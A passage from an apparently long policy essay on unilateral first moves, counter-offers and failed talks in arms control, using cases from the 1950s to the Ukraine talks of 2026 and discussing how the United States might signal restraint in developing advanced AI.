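GRIT also worked on people who were inclined to compete. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. The subjects played ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time, then faced GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

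Of these experiments, the most useful to someone drafting an invitation tested wording. In Lindskold and Finch's *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (1981), 48 subjects received one of two handwritten notes, or none, after the tenth round. One note said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will". The other said that the writer would cooperate because that would earn them both the most points. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. Governments usually write something close to the conditional note to each other.

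In the 1978 experiment, GRIT came with messages and tit-for-tat did not, so the messages might explain GRIT's whole advantage. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. Its 80 subjects played a game described as an arms race against either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and drew the most when combined with communication. But subjects also took advantage of GRIT more often. Communication made them deceive it less, but did not solve the problem.

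These experiments are decent evidence that people respond better to an announced, unconditional step than to silent reciprocity, but they are little help in judging how big a risk a government should take. Subjects who guessed wrong lost some points and played again a minute later, while a government that guesses wrong about a rival's weapons may not get another chance. The government also has to work out from intelligence reports whether the rival cooperated at all.

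Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model more directly, with 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University. The experimenters paired them at random and used cash payoffs to make each player either sincere or an exploiter. The payoffs ranged from nothing to $1 in the second round and ranked the outcomes in the same order as the table above. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was sincere. Kydd's mechanism appeared in the results. Pairs of sincere players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Sincere players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when those stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 percent when they were highest.

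But where trust started at one-third, 60 to 80 percent of sincere pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. This happened even though the experimenters had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. Two governments that both want restraint might therefore fail to learn that the other wants it too, even after a well-chosen first move.

### Three first moves

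#### Kennedy, June 1963

For years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the atmosphere but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year. The Americans, who had once asked for as many as 20, reduced their demand to seven. Khrushchev believed, apparently after a misunderstanding with American negotiators, that the Americans would accept three, and he resented being asked for more.

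In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Belfer Center notes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book and saw mistrust as a major obstacle to shared interests such as avoiding nuclear war. The announcement looks a lot like GRIT, since it was public, limited and easy to reverse.

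Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Moscow soon stopped jamming Voice of America. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. He had rejected almost the same treaty when the United States and Britain offered it in August 1962. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. They reached agreement by dropping the part they could not agree on, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for more than a quarter of a century.

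By Kydd's standard, Kennedy's step was a weak signal. The United States had finished a series of atmospheric tests in November and could resume testing, so a president who wanted to exploit Soviet restraint could have said the same thing. Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks, which Kennedy announced in the same speech. Perhaps Kennedy's tone mattered more than the suspension, since praising the Soviet people's achievements carried some political risk at home.

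#### Gorbachev, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up much more with his first move. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. In July 1986 he let American scientists from a private organisation install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which partly addressed the old complaint about verification.

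The Reagan administration kept testing. It said that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before stopping, and that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada. After almost 19 months and more than 20 American tests, the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The complaint about hurried tests was a fair objection to the first few months, when Moscow may have given up little, but it became weaker with each extension. The American need for tests was an objection that did not depend on Soviet sincerity. Reagan did not want mutual restraint, and being certain that Gorbachev wanted it would not have changed that. In the example above, this puts the chance of a matching step close to zero, so no step is worth taking for the sake of a reply.

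Gorbachev did eventually persuade Washington, though largely by other means. Kydd's theory can explain this as the effect of steps that an expansionist leader would have refused to take, such as withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studies nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, not including the moratorium, and argues that American officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders had risked their own political position by acting against the interests of the military or other powerful groups. Bowen doubts that what the state gives up is the deciding factor. The large troop cut that Gorbachev announced in December 1988 is one of five cases in which Bowen thinks the Americans judged Soviet intentions correctly.

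#### Bush and Gorbachev, autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not delay the American withdrawal to wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a very similar list and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

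Together, the two governments withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty. The treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate. They moved faster this time by giving up verification. Neither side had the right to inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it had promised.

Both presidents had strong reasons to act anyway. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and neither president wanted its smaller nuclear weapons scattered among new states or in the hands of rebellious officers. Many of the American weapons had also lost their purpose. Short-range missiles in western Germany could reach little except eastern Germany, which had belonged to NATO since the country reunified in 1990.

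| First move | Sacrifice | Did the other side want the same restraint? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suspends atmospheric tests, 1963 | Small | Yes, without inspections | Treaty in eight weeks |
| USSR suspends all tests, 1985 | Grew with each extension | No | None; tests resume in 1987 |
| US withdraws tactical weapons, 1991 | Modest, though thousands of weapons | Yes, urgently | Matched in eight days |

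### Did the gestures matter?

The results in the table may be a problem for GRIT. The first move that required the largest sacrifice failed, and the two that succeeded called for the other government to do something it had its own reasons to do. Perhaps the conditions at the time, rather than the first moves, produced the agreements. In 1963 the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both countries, and both had recently finished atmospheric tests and were under pressure over radioactive fallout. In 1991 the Soviet collapse might have been enough to produce an agreement without a first move.

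*Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article on arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation according to what the rivals want from the race. That is the right place to start, as I. William Zartman's idea of ripeness would suggest. The article also describes how signals can fail even when both sides' preferences favour cooperation, because of poor intelligence, misinterpretation, deliberate deception or a government's weak control over its own forces.

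Conditions do not explain everything, though. After the missile crisis ended in October 1962, the two sides spent the next seven months arguing about the number of inspections. In 1991 a negotiated withdrawal would probably have taken far too long, since the Soviet Union had only three months left. A first move seems to have helped governments act, and act sooner, on an interest they already shared. This fits Patchen's (1987) review of laboratory and international studies, *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, which concludes that general reciprocity works well when a state adds unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. Little of this evidence suggests that a gesture can make a government want restraint when it expects to gain more by racing.

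### Restraint with advanced AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could show rivals that it would hold back if it were building very powerful AI. By restraint they mean that the United States would keep building AI but commit itself not to use it to threaten another country's survival. They worry that China or another adversary might come to expect an American "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lasting ability to get its way in everything, and might start a war to prevent it. They do not claim that such an advantage is possible, only that a frightened government might act on the belief that it is.

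A promise of restraint by the American government is hard to believe for two reasons. The officials who make it may be sincere, but they can be replaced, and power may change them. Even a penalty that seems enormous today may not deter a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger.

This second difficulty defeats most costly signals. Suppose that using the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive government, and that it can avoid a preventive war by spending 60 now on a show of good faith. It will spend the 60 because it can still take the 100 afterwards. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one here. Likewise, in Kydd's model, if the later round is worth 50 times the first, then α is 0.02, and an exploiter will fake restraint whenever it sees more than a 1 percent chance that its rival will hold back in turn.

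A penalty that a government suffers only if it breaks its word is better in principle, because it changes what the government will want to do later. In the same example, the penalty would have to be at least 100 to restrain an aggressive government as well as a peaceful one. The rival would then not need to know which it was facing. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation could ever be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power would care less what other governments thought.

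| Act of restraint | What a rival could see | Why it might not be reassured |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges and regular talks | The statements, and whether they stay consistent | Words are free |
| A law requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike | The text, and any attempt to change it | Covert action could escape it |
| Respect for other states' sovereignty in the rules AI models are trained to follow | The published rules | Models do not reliably obey, and whoever holds a model can retrain it cheaply |
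| Many American AI chips kept in a country Washington does not control | The chips and the buildings | They may be worth too little, or Washington might seize them back |
| No secret AI system able to threaten other states | Very little | A rival would have to track computing power across the United States |

The chip proposal is probably the most interesting of these. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today. They expect that several weaker measures together might be enough if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. The United States would then only have to reduce the rival's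 fear enough that war no longer looked worthwhile.

A pause in development, which an invitation to limit frontier AI would eventually be about, is in one respect a better signal than spending money. It gives up some of the lead that an exploiter wants most, so it should hurt an exploiter more than a state that wants mutual restraint. But the rival has to be able to see the pause. Kennedy could suspend atmospheric nuclear tests and be believed because other countries would have detected one. If an American company stopped training its largest model, its data centres would still be busy serving customers. As with an underground test ban without inspections, Chinese officials would have no easy way to tell whether the pause was real, because training could have moved to another site.

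## Counter-offers, and how to tell a serious one from a refusal

An invited state that will neither match a first move nor accept the proposed talks can reply with its own terms. Such a counter-offer can lead to a treaty, as Khrushchev's proposal for a partial test ban did in 1963. It can also let a state refuse without taking the blame. Outsiders often cannot tell a serious offer from a refusal at the time, because a government that wants to stall will make its reply look as serious as it can.

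### Six ways to change an offer

The simplest counter-offer accepts part of a proposal and leaves out the rest, as Khrushchev did when he left out underground nuclear tests. But a government can accept only the part that suits it and leave out whatever made the proposal fair to the other side.

An invited state can also widen the agenda. If the United States invited China to discuss limits on AI training, China might ask to discuss chip export controls too. That request would be relevant because training depends on chips, though American officials might call it a diversion. A demand to settle American arms sales to Taiwan first would be much harder to connect to the subject.

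A government can reply by proposing to reverse the order of the steps, as Gromyko's counter-plan did in 1946, or to change who takes part, as Russia did in 2026 when it called for Britain and France to join nuclear talks. It can also ask for more than the inviting state has offered, or propose something the other side must reject, as China's Fu Cong did in 2020 when he asked the United States to cut its arsenal to China's size first.

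### The joker, and what states gain from talks that fail

*The Politics of Disarmament* (Spanier and Nogee, 1962), a study of Soviet-American "gamesmanship", describes how governments design proposals to fail. A government offers a plan with wide public appeal but includes at least one clause, the "joker", that its rival cannot accept. When the rival rejects the whole plan because of that clause, the government can tell the world that the rival opposes disarmament.

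Some invented numbers show why such a plan needs a joker. Suppose a government would lose 10 units if its plan became a treaty, and would gain 2 in public sympathy if the rival refused. If q is the chance of acceptance, making the proposal is worth

2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q,

which is above zero only if q is below one-sixth. The joker keeps q low. A government that would gain 5 from the treaty can expect 2 + 3q, so it wants the chance of acceptance to rise.

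The rival can take advantage of this difference by accepting the popular parts of the plan and offering to negotiate over the joker. This may raise the chance of a treaty to one-half, which would make the plan worth 3.5 to the sincere author and −4 to the insincere one. The insincere author would then have a reason to withdraw the plan or add another joker.

Public sympathy is one of several gains a government can get from talks. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, listed others in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) and called them side effects. Talks keep a channel open and can delay an attack, because a rival may hold back while it hopes for a settlement. They reveal something about the other side's aims and capabilities. A government can also use them to deceive its rival, make propaganda or influence third parties, such as an anxious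 ally.

Governments that want an agreement also enjoy these gains, so the gains do not prove bad faith. A more useful test is whether an agreement would end them. An emergency channel would survive a settlement, but a government using talks to gain time for an offensive would have to give up the offensive.

### 1955: Moscow accepts, and Washington reconsiders

In the spring of 1955 the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union were discussing disarmament in a UN subcommittee in London. For weeks the Soviet delegate objected to the timing of a British and French plan and to the powers it gave inspectors. On 10 May he presented a new proposal. According to UK Parliament's *HC Deb 13 June 1955 vol 542 cc270-3* (1955), the British delegate told the House of Commons that the new proposal adopted several key proposals he and his Western colleagues had urged for many weeks.

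| Subject | Western position | Soviet proposal of 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Troops of the US, USSR and China | 1 to 1.5 million each | The same |
| Troops of Britain and France | 650,000 each | The same |
| Ban on nuclear weapons | After three-quarters of the troop cuts | The same |
| Inspection | Wide powers from the start | Posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields first, wider powers later |
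| Foreign bases | No such demand | Close them |

The troop ceilings would have required much deeper cuts from Moscow than from Washington. Khrushchev later said that the Soviet Union had about 5.8 million troops in 1955, roughly twice the American number. But the proposal may also have contained a joker, a condition included because the other side would reject it. It called for the United States to give up its bases in allied countries around the Soviet Union, which it relied on heavily and was unlikely to abandon.

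The Western governments now had to decide whether they still wanted what they had proposed. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that on 26 May Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, was still asking departments to study his recommendations and report back in perhaps four weeks. At the Geneva summit in July, Eisenhower made a different proposal, "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. On 6 September Stassen told the subcommittee that the United States was placing a reservation on all the substantive positions it had taken there before Geneva. The United States no longer stood by its old proposals, even where Moscow had agreed to them, though it had not formally withdrawn them.

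There was a reasonable defence of this. UK Parliament's *HC Deb 30 November 1955 vol 546 cc2300-1* (1955) records that the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, said the West had always made its proposals conditional on a comprehensive agreement with effective control, which Moscow had not accepted. The Soviet proposal itself acknowledged that a country could hide nuclear material from inspectors. Eisenhower had also appointed Stassen in March to conduct the American review, so it was not an excuse invented after 10 May.

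Still, the difficulty of finding hidden bombs was a poor reason to abandon the troop ceilings, because inspectors could have counted soldiers far more easily. Washington had probably been comfortable with low ceilings partly because it expected Moscow to refuse them.

The Soviet position changed as well. In a speech printed by the United Nations (1956), a Western delegate complained that Moscow had dropped the link it made on 10 May between nuclear and conventional disarmament. Neither government had to show that it would have signed its own proposal.

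### Hanoi, 2019: Yongbyon and one more thing

When Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, in return for relief from sanctions. Trump asked for more, and the summit ended without an agreement. The two governments then described the offers differently:

| | North Korean account | American account |
|---|---|---|
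| What Kim offered | All plutonium and uranium facilities at Yongbyon, permanently dismantled with American experts present | Yongbyon, without a precise definition of what that covered |
| What he wanted | Relief from the civilian parts of five of the eleven UN sanctions resolutions | Relief from almost all sanctions except those on weapons |
| What Trump wanted | One more measure beyond Yongbyon | Other nuclear sites too, and steps on warheads and missiles |

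Both accounts of the sanctions could be accurate. The five resolutions, from 2016 and 2017, banned exports such as coal, iron, seafood and textiles and restricted oil imports. Kim was therefore asking for relief from fewer than half of the resolutions but most of the economic pressure. Yongbyon posed a similar problem. It was North Korea's only known source of plutonium, but American officials believed the country was also enriching uranium elsewhere.

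The United States responded by demanding more, though how much more is unclear. Reuters reported a month later that Trump had handed Kim a document calling on North Korea to transfer its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. That demand looks like a joker, since few people could object in principle to North Korean disarmament and Kim was very unlikely to hand over his weapons.

However, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that Trump also asked Kim to add something to his offer or to accept a percentage cut in sanctions, and that Kim refused. Bolton disliked the idea of a small deal and wrote the book after falling out with Trump, so he had reason to portray the president as too eager. If he was right, Trump made one counter-offer in writing and a much milder one in conversation, and Kim's offer was closer to all or nothing than the North Korean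 account suggests.

### Ukraine: which comes first, the ceasefire or the settlement?

On 10 May 2025 the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Poland joined President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv and demanded that Russia accept an unconditional 30-day ceasefire from 12 May or face new sanctions. Within hours Vladimir Putin, without refusing a truce, proposed that direct talks come first. The two sides would meet in Istanbul on 15 May and might agree on a ceasefire there.

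Trump told Ukraine to accept the meeting immediately. Zelensky, who had wanted the ceasefire first, said he would wait for Putin in Turkey, but Putin sent a delegation led by an aide. The two sides met on 16 May and agreed to exchange 1,000 prisoners each, but did not agree on a ceasefire.

On 2 June Russia presented its terms for a ceasefire. Ukraine could withdraw from the rest of the four regions that Russia claimed to have annexed, or accept a package that included an end to foreign arms deliveries and mobilisation. Moscow was now demanding much of what it wanted from a settlement as a condition of a ceasefire. In August, after meeting Putin in Alaska, Trump dropped his demand for a ceasefire before a settlement.

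| Date | Kyiv's order | Moscow's order |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 30-day ceasefire, then talks | Talks, which might produce a ceasefire |
| December 2025 | Draft settlement, ceasefire of at least 60 days, referendum | Ukrainian withdrawal from the rest of the Donetsk region as part of a deal |
| November 2026 | Ceasefire on the front line, then a settlement | Security arrangements first, then an end to the fighting |

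The sequence proposed in December 2025 came closest to a compromise. Zelensky published a 20-point draft after weeks of negotiation with Washington. He said Ukrainians would have to approve one part, a free economic zone in the Donbas, by referendum. The vote would require a real ceasefire of at least 60 days (Soha, 2026). Russia would have known most of the terms before it stopped fighting, and Ukrainians would not have had to vote during bombardment. But the draft left open the question of territory, which mattered most to both sides.

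Three-way talks with the United States followed in January and February 2026 and then stopped for nine months. When they resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused the Europeans of wanting a truce to buy time for Kyiv, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Not Simply Agree to Ceasefire* (2026). He said Russia would not enter another truce without knowing what would come next. But a source on the Ukrainian side said in NV's *Lavrov rejects immediate ceasefire ahead of talks on security guarantees* (2026) that the war had to end before anyone built a new security order in Europe.

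The Ukrainian news site Glavcom thought Lavrov had softened his position, since he now seemed to say what would make a truce acceptable. That is possible, but the question of what would follow a truce had also become much larger. *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026), from YAC News, an advocacy site hostile to Moscow, reports that a Kremlin aide wanted NATO to return to the positions it held before 1997. Sixteen of its 32 members have joined since then. NATO could not settle such a demand quickly, even if it wanted to.

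The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, also set conditions. She said on 9 November that substantive talks on Europe's security could begin only after a ceasefire and had to include NATO allies and EU members, according to Glavred, another Ukrainian site.

The Abu Dhabi round produced a large prisoner exchange but no major progress on peace, according to Scripps News' *Russia-Ukraine talks yield prisoner exchange but no major progress toward peace* (2026). Davyd Arakhamia, one of Ukraine's negotiators, was more hopeful, telling reporters that the talks could succeed before the end of the year (Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026)). On 29 November Zelensky repeated that Ukraine would stop fighting along the current front line and then negotiate. He called this "a very big compromise", since it would leave Russian troops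 on the Ukrainian land they hold (Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy Says Ukraine Ready for Ceasefire on Front Line*).

American officials disagree about whether Moscow is serious about peace talks. *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (Hyatt, 2026) relays a claim by unnamed NATO officials that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told allies on 3 December that Moscow was not serious. Jared Kushner, one of Trump's envoys, had just told reporters that the Russians wanted a permanent peace.

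*Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that by 4 December the two sides had no date for another round. That day the British and French governments called for an immediate ceasefire and urged Russia to commit to the next round, without making either request conditional on the other. *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) accuses Moscow of "blatant stalling tactics".

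Washington now supports a European seat at the talks. But the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called European participation "very, very problematic", citing a transcript of an alleged call between the British and French leaders; both governments say the transcript is fake (Arab News' *Britain, France accuse Russia of ‘new low’ over ‘fake’ transcript*). Moscow has now reversed the order, widened the agenda and objected to the participants. Its order has prevailed in practice, because the two sides are discussing a settlement while the war continues.

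### Five tests

These cases suggest five signs that a counter-offer is serious:

1. Its author could carry it out.
2. It would cost its author something.
3. The author pursues it in private as well as in public.
4. It answers a concern that the other side has stated.
5. The author stands by it after the other side accepts part of it.

| Test | Soviet proposal, 1955 | American demand, 2019 | Russian offer of talks, 2025 |
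|---|---|---|---|
| Can be carried out | Troop cuts, yes; nuclear ban, hard to check | Only over many years | Yes, within days |
| Costs its author something | Large troop cuts | Sanctions pressure | Almost nothing |
| Pursued in private | Published the same evening | Yes | Yes |
| Answers a stated concern | Yes on troops and timing, only partly on inspection | No, Kim wanted early relief | No, Kyiv wanted the fighting to stop |
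| Survives partial acceptance | Barely tested | Perhaps, if Bolton is right | Talks began, but with harsh terms for a truce |

The Russian offer passes the feasibility test because a meeting is easy to arrange. A government that wants to stall will propose something it can do at once, so the test should apply to the promised result as well as to the next meeting.

The second test can also mislead, because a state that makes a counter-offer, unlike one that makes a first move, gives up nothing until the other side accepts. The Soviet troop cuts of 1955 may also have been a smaller sacrifice than they seemed. In August Moscow announced that it would cut 640,000 troops without any agreement, which suggests it wanted a smaller army anyway.

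Secrecy is weak evidence of whether an offer is serious. Kennedy's first move in 1963 was entirely public, and it helped lead to a treaty. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov says that in Abu Dhabi Moscow gave the other delegations a detailed description of the settlement it wants, according to Report's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026). Such detail would normally be a good sign, but outsiders cannot see the document, and a detailed plan can still contain a joker, a term included to make the other side refuse.

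A reply may also address the concerns of a third party rather than those of the state receiving it. Putin's offer of May 2025 did little for Kyiv, which wanted the shooting to stop, but it gave Trump the talks he had been asking for and made it harder for the Europeans to win his support for sanctions. This fits Iklé's category of effects on third parties.

Partial acceptance is probably the best of the five tests, because it makes the state that made the proposal act. Kyiv tried it in May 2025 by agreeing to talks without a truce, and within three weeks it had Russia's actual terms for a truce. But the test is risky for the state that uses it. Ukraine gave up its demand that a truce come first and got only prisoner exchanges in return. The test can also be unfair to the state that made the proposal. Macmillan reasonably objected in 1955 that ceilings without inspection were not what the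 West had offered.

A proposal can fail most of these tests and still lead to an agreement. Many people thought Ronald Reagan's "zero option" of 1981, under which Moscow would scrap all its medium-range missiles, was designed to be refused, but it became the basis of a treaty six years later. A government that suspects a proposal was designed to be refused should therefore check whether it could accept the terms before refusing, because its rival may find it hard to withdraw the offer.

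## How talks fail, and what a failure leaves behind

Even when an invited state replies seriously, the two governments may never reach an agreement. What each of them demands before trying again depends partly on how the last attempt failed. There are at least five kinds of failure:

1. Talks never convene, because the two sides cannot agree on terms for meeting. Neither learns much about what the other would have accepted. They can try again without having to undo anything, but dropping a condition stated in public is awkward.
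2. Talks deadlock. The delegations at least find out exactly what they disagree about, so a later invitation can concentrate on that.
3. One side walks out. It usually says what would bring it back, and may look weak if it returns without getting it.
4. A government suspends talks over a quarrel about something else, as China did with nuclear talks in 2024. Both may still want an agreement, but the next invitation has to wait until the quarrel dies down or leaders decide to separate the two subjects.
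5. One side attacks the other while talks are under way. The next invitation may then look like preparation for another attack.

The US-Soviet talks on missiles in Europe went through the first four before they produced a treaty.

### Missiles in Europe, 1979–87

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) explains that NATO ministers responded on 12 December 1979 by linking new American missiles to proposals for negotiations with Moscow. NATO would begin installing 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles at the end of 1983 unless talks succeeded first. Unlike most invitations to negotiate, this one specified what would follow a refusal and when.

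Moscow replied that NATO had destroyed the basis for talks and would have to revoke its decision first. Two weeks after the decision, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which halted all treaty negotiations, according to FAS's *Nitze on INF Terminology* (INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces). But in mid-1980 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the West German chancellor that he would negotiate without a revocation, and preliminary talks opened in Geneva that October. The condition had lasted about seven months, much less time than the American demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. Delay hurt Moscow, which had set the condition, because NATO's preparations continued with or without talks.

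In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Moscow would have had to destroy hundreds of working missiles in return for the cancellation of American ones not yet in Europe. ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, describes the offer as looking like "an attempt to sabotage the negotiations". The Soviets argued that the two alliances were already about equal if British and French missiles were counted, but Washington refused to count them.

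In July 1982 the chief American and Soviet negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, tried to break the deadlock themselves. On a walk in the mountains near Geneva, they worked out a compromise that each could imagine defending at home. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The American launchers would carry 300 cruise missiles with one warhead each, and the Soviet ones would be SS-20s with 225 warheads in all. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia. Neither man had the authority to accept these terms, and both governments rejected them. Officials in Washington disliked giving up the Pershing II, which could reach its targets in minutes, when Moscow would keep fast missiles of its own.

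West Germany's parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Moscow said it would return only if NATO restored the situation before the deployment. This was a harsher version of the condition it had dropped in 1980, because NATO would now have to remove missiles instead of cancelling a plan.

The Soviet Union returned to negotiations in March 1985, although NATO had not removed any missiles and was still installing more. The two governments had agreed in January to new talks that also covered long-range missiles and weapons in space, so Moscow could say it was joining a different negotiation. It also got to discuss the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme, which greatly worried Soviet leaders.

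*1987 nuclear disarmament* records that when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, they agreed in principle to remove their medium-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. Gorbachev no longer insisted on counting British and French missiles, but he would accept the agreement only if Reagan confined research on the Strategic Defense Initiative to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

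On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this linkage and offered a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. That summer he agreed to give up the last 100 warheads, and the two leaders signed the treaty on 8 December. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet. The Reykjavik summit had failed, but both governments learned from it that only missile defence still stood in the way of this treaty.

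#### Did the deployment bring agreement?

Brookings (2016) examines why a treaty was possible in 1985–87 but not in 1981–83. Supporters of the deployment say that Moscow had little reason to give up its SS-20s for missiles that Western protesters might stop anyway, but had something to gain from a trade once the Pershings were in West Germany. Gorbachev later compared the Pershings to a pistol held to his country's head.

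But the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks. It then put more of its own missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Burr says NATO's decision contributed to the collapse of détente, the easing of East-West tension in the 1970s. Air & Space Forces Magazine judges that the United States had acted on European concerns but ended up with "ownership of the problem" when many Europeans blamed it for an arms race.

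Other explanations give more credit to Gorbachev. He thought his predecessors had been wrong to deploy the SS-20, wanted to spend less on weapons, and accepted inspections on Soviet territory that earlier leaders had resisted for decades. The missiles also do not easily explain the timing of his concession in February 1987, because they had been in place for more than three years. However, his predecessor's government had already agreed to return to the talks two months before he took office. Kieninger emphasises the patience of George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who from 1982 tried to build working relations that both governments could rely on in a crisis.

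The deployment and Gorbachev were probably both necessary for this treaty. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in 1983, faced the same missiles and left the talks, so the deployment was not enough. Gorbachev might have cut the SS-20s anyway, but without American missiles to remove, he would have had little to show his generals. A government that builds up its forces may not repeat this success, because NATO's deployment first led to a walkout, and NATO had no control over who would lead the Soviet Union next.

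### Korea: an accepted invitation and two years of talks

On 30 June 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, broadcast an offer to discuss an armistice. The Chinese and North Korean commanders accepted within two days, changing only the place and time. Talks began on 10 July, after about a year of fighting, but the two sides did not sign an armistice until 27 July 1953. Nearly half of American casualties in the war came after the talks began.

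The Communist delegation broke off the Korean armistice talks on 23 August 1951, accusing the other side of bombing the neutral zone. The talks resumed two months later at a new site. By the spring of 1952 the delegations had settled nearly everything except what to do with prisoners of war. The Geneva Convention of 1949 required armies to send prisoners home once the fighting ended, but the United States would not send anyone back by force. The UN Command told the other side that only about 70,000 of some 170,000 prisoners and interned civilians wanted to return. China could hardly accept this without admitting that many of its soldiers did not want to go home.

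The UN Command suspended the Korean armistice talks indefinitely on 8 October 1952, and they did not resume until 26 April 1953. By then Stalin had died, and China had offered to hand prisoners who refused to go home over to a neutral state. Historians disagree about how much Stalin's death, American hints about nuclear weapons and the war's burden on China each contributed to this concession.

The stalemate at the front may have prolonged the argument. Min's *Painful Words* analysed all the armistice transcripts by computer and found that negotiators were more obstinate when the fighting was indecisive. This finding fits poorly with the idea that a stalemate makes parties ready to settle. Perhaps it makes them ready to meet, and then gives each a reason to show that it can hold out longer.

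### When talks hasten peace and when they serve the fighting

Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025) records, for each day of 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, whether the two sides were negotiating. He counts only exchanges in which official representatives made or assessed offers to end the fighting, directly or through a mediator, whether sincerely or not. The two sides negotiated on 17 percent of the 36,834 days of war.

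| Who initiated the talks | Periods of talks | Ended the war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warring states | 113 | 38 | 33.6% |
| Mainly outsiders | 76 | 11 | 14.5% |
| All | 189 | 49 | 25.9% |

Talks with a mediator can still belong in the first row. Theodore Roosevelt mediated the 1905 conference that ended the Russo-Japanese War, but Japan had quietly asked him to offer his help. Min also puts all three periods of the Korean talks in that row, although two of them failed.

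Min studied when talks begin and when they succeed using a multistate model, a method that medical researchers use to follow patients through the stages of a disease. On any day, a war is in one of three states: fighting without talks, fighting with talks, or over. The model estimates what makes a war more likely to move between these states. Min mainly tested the effect of how one-sided the battles had been over the previous 60 days, controlling for factors such as the two sides' power, shared borders and alliances.

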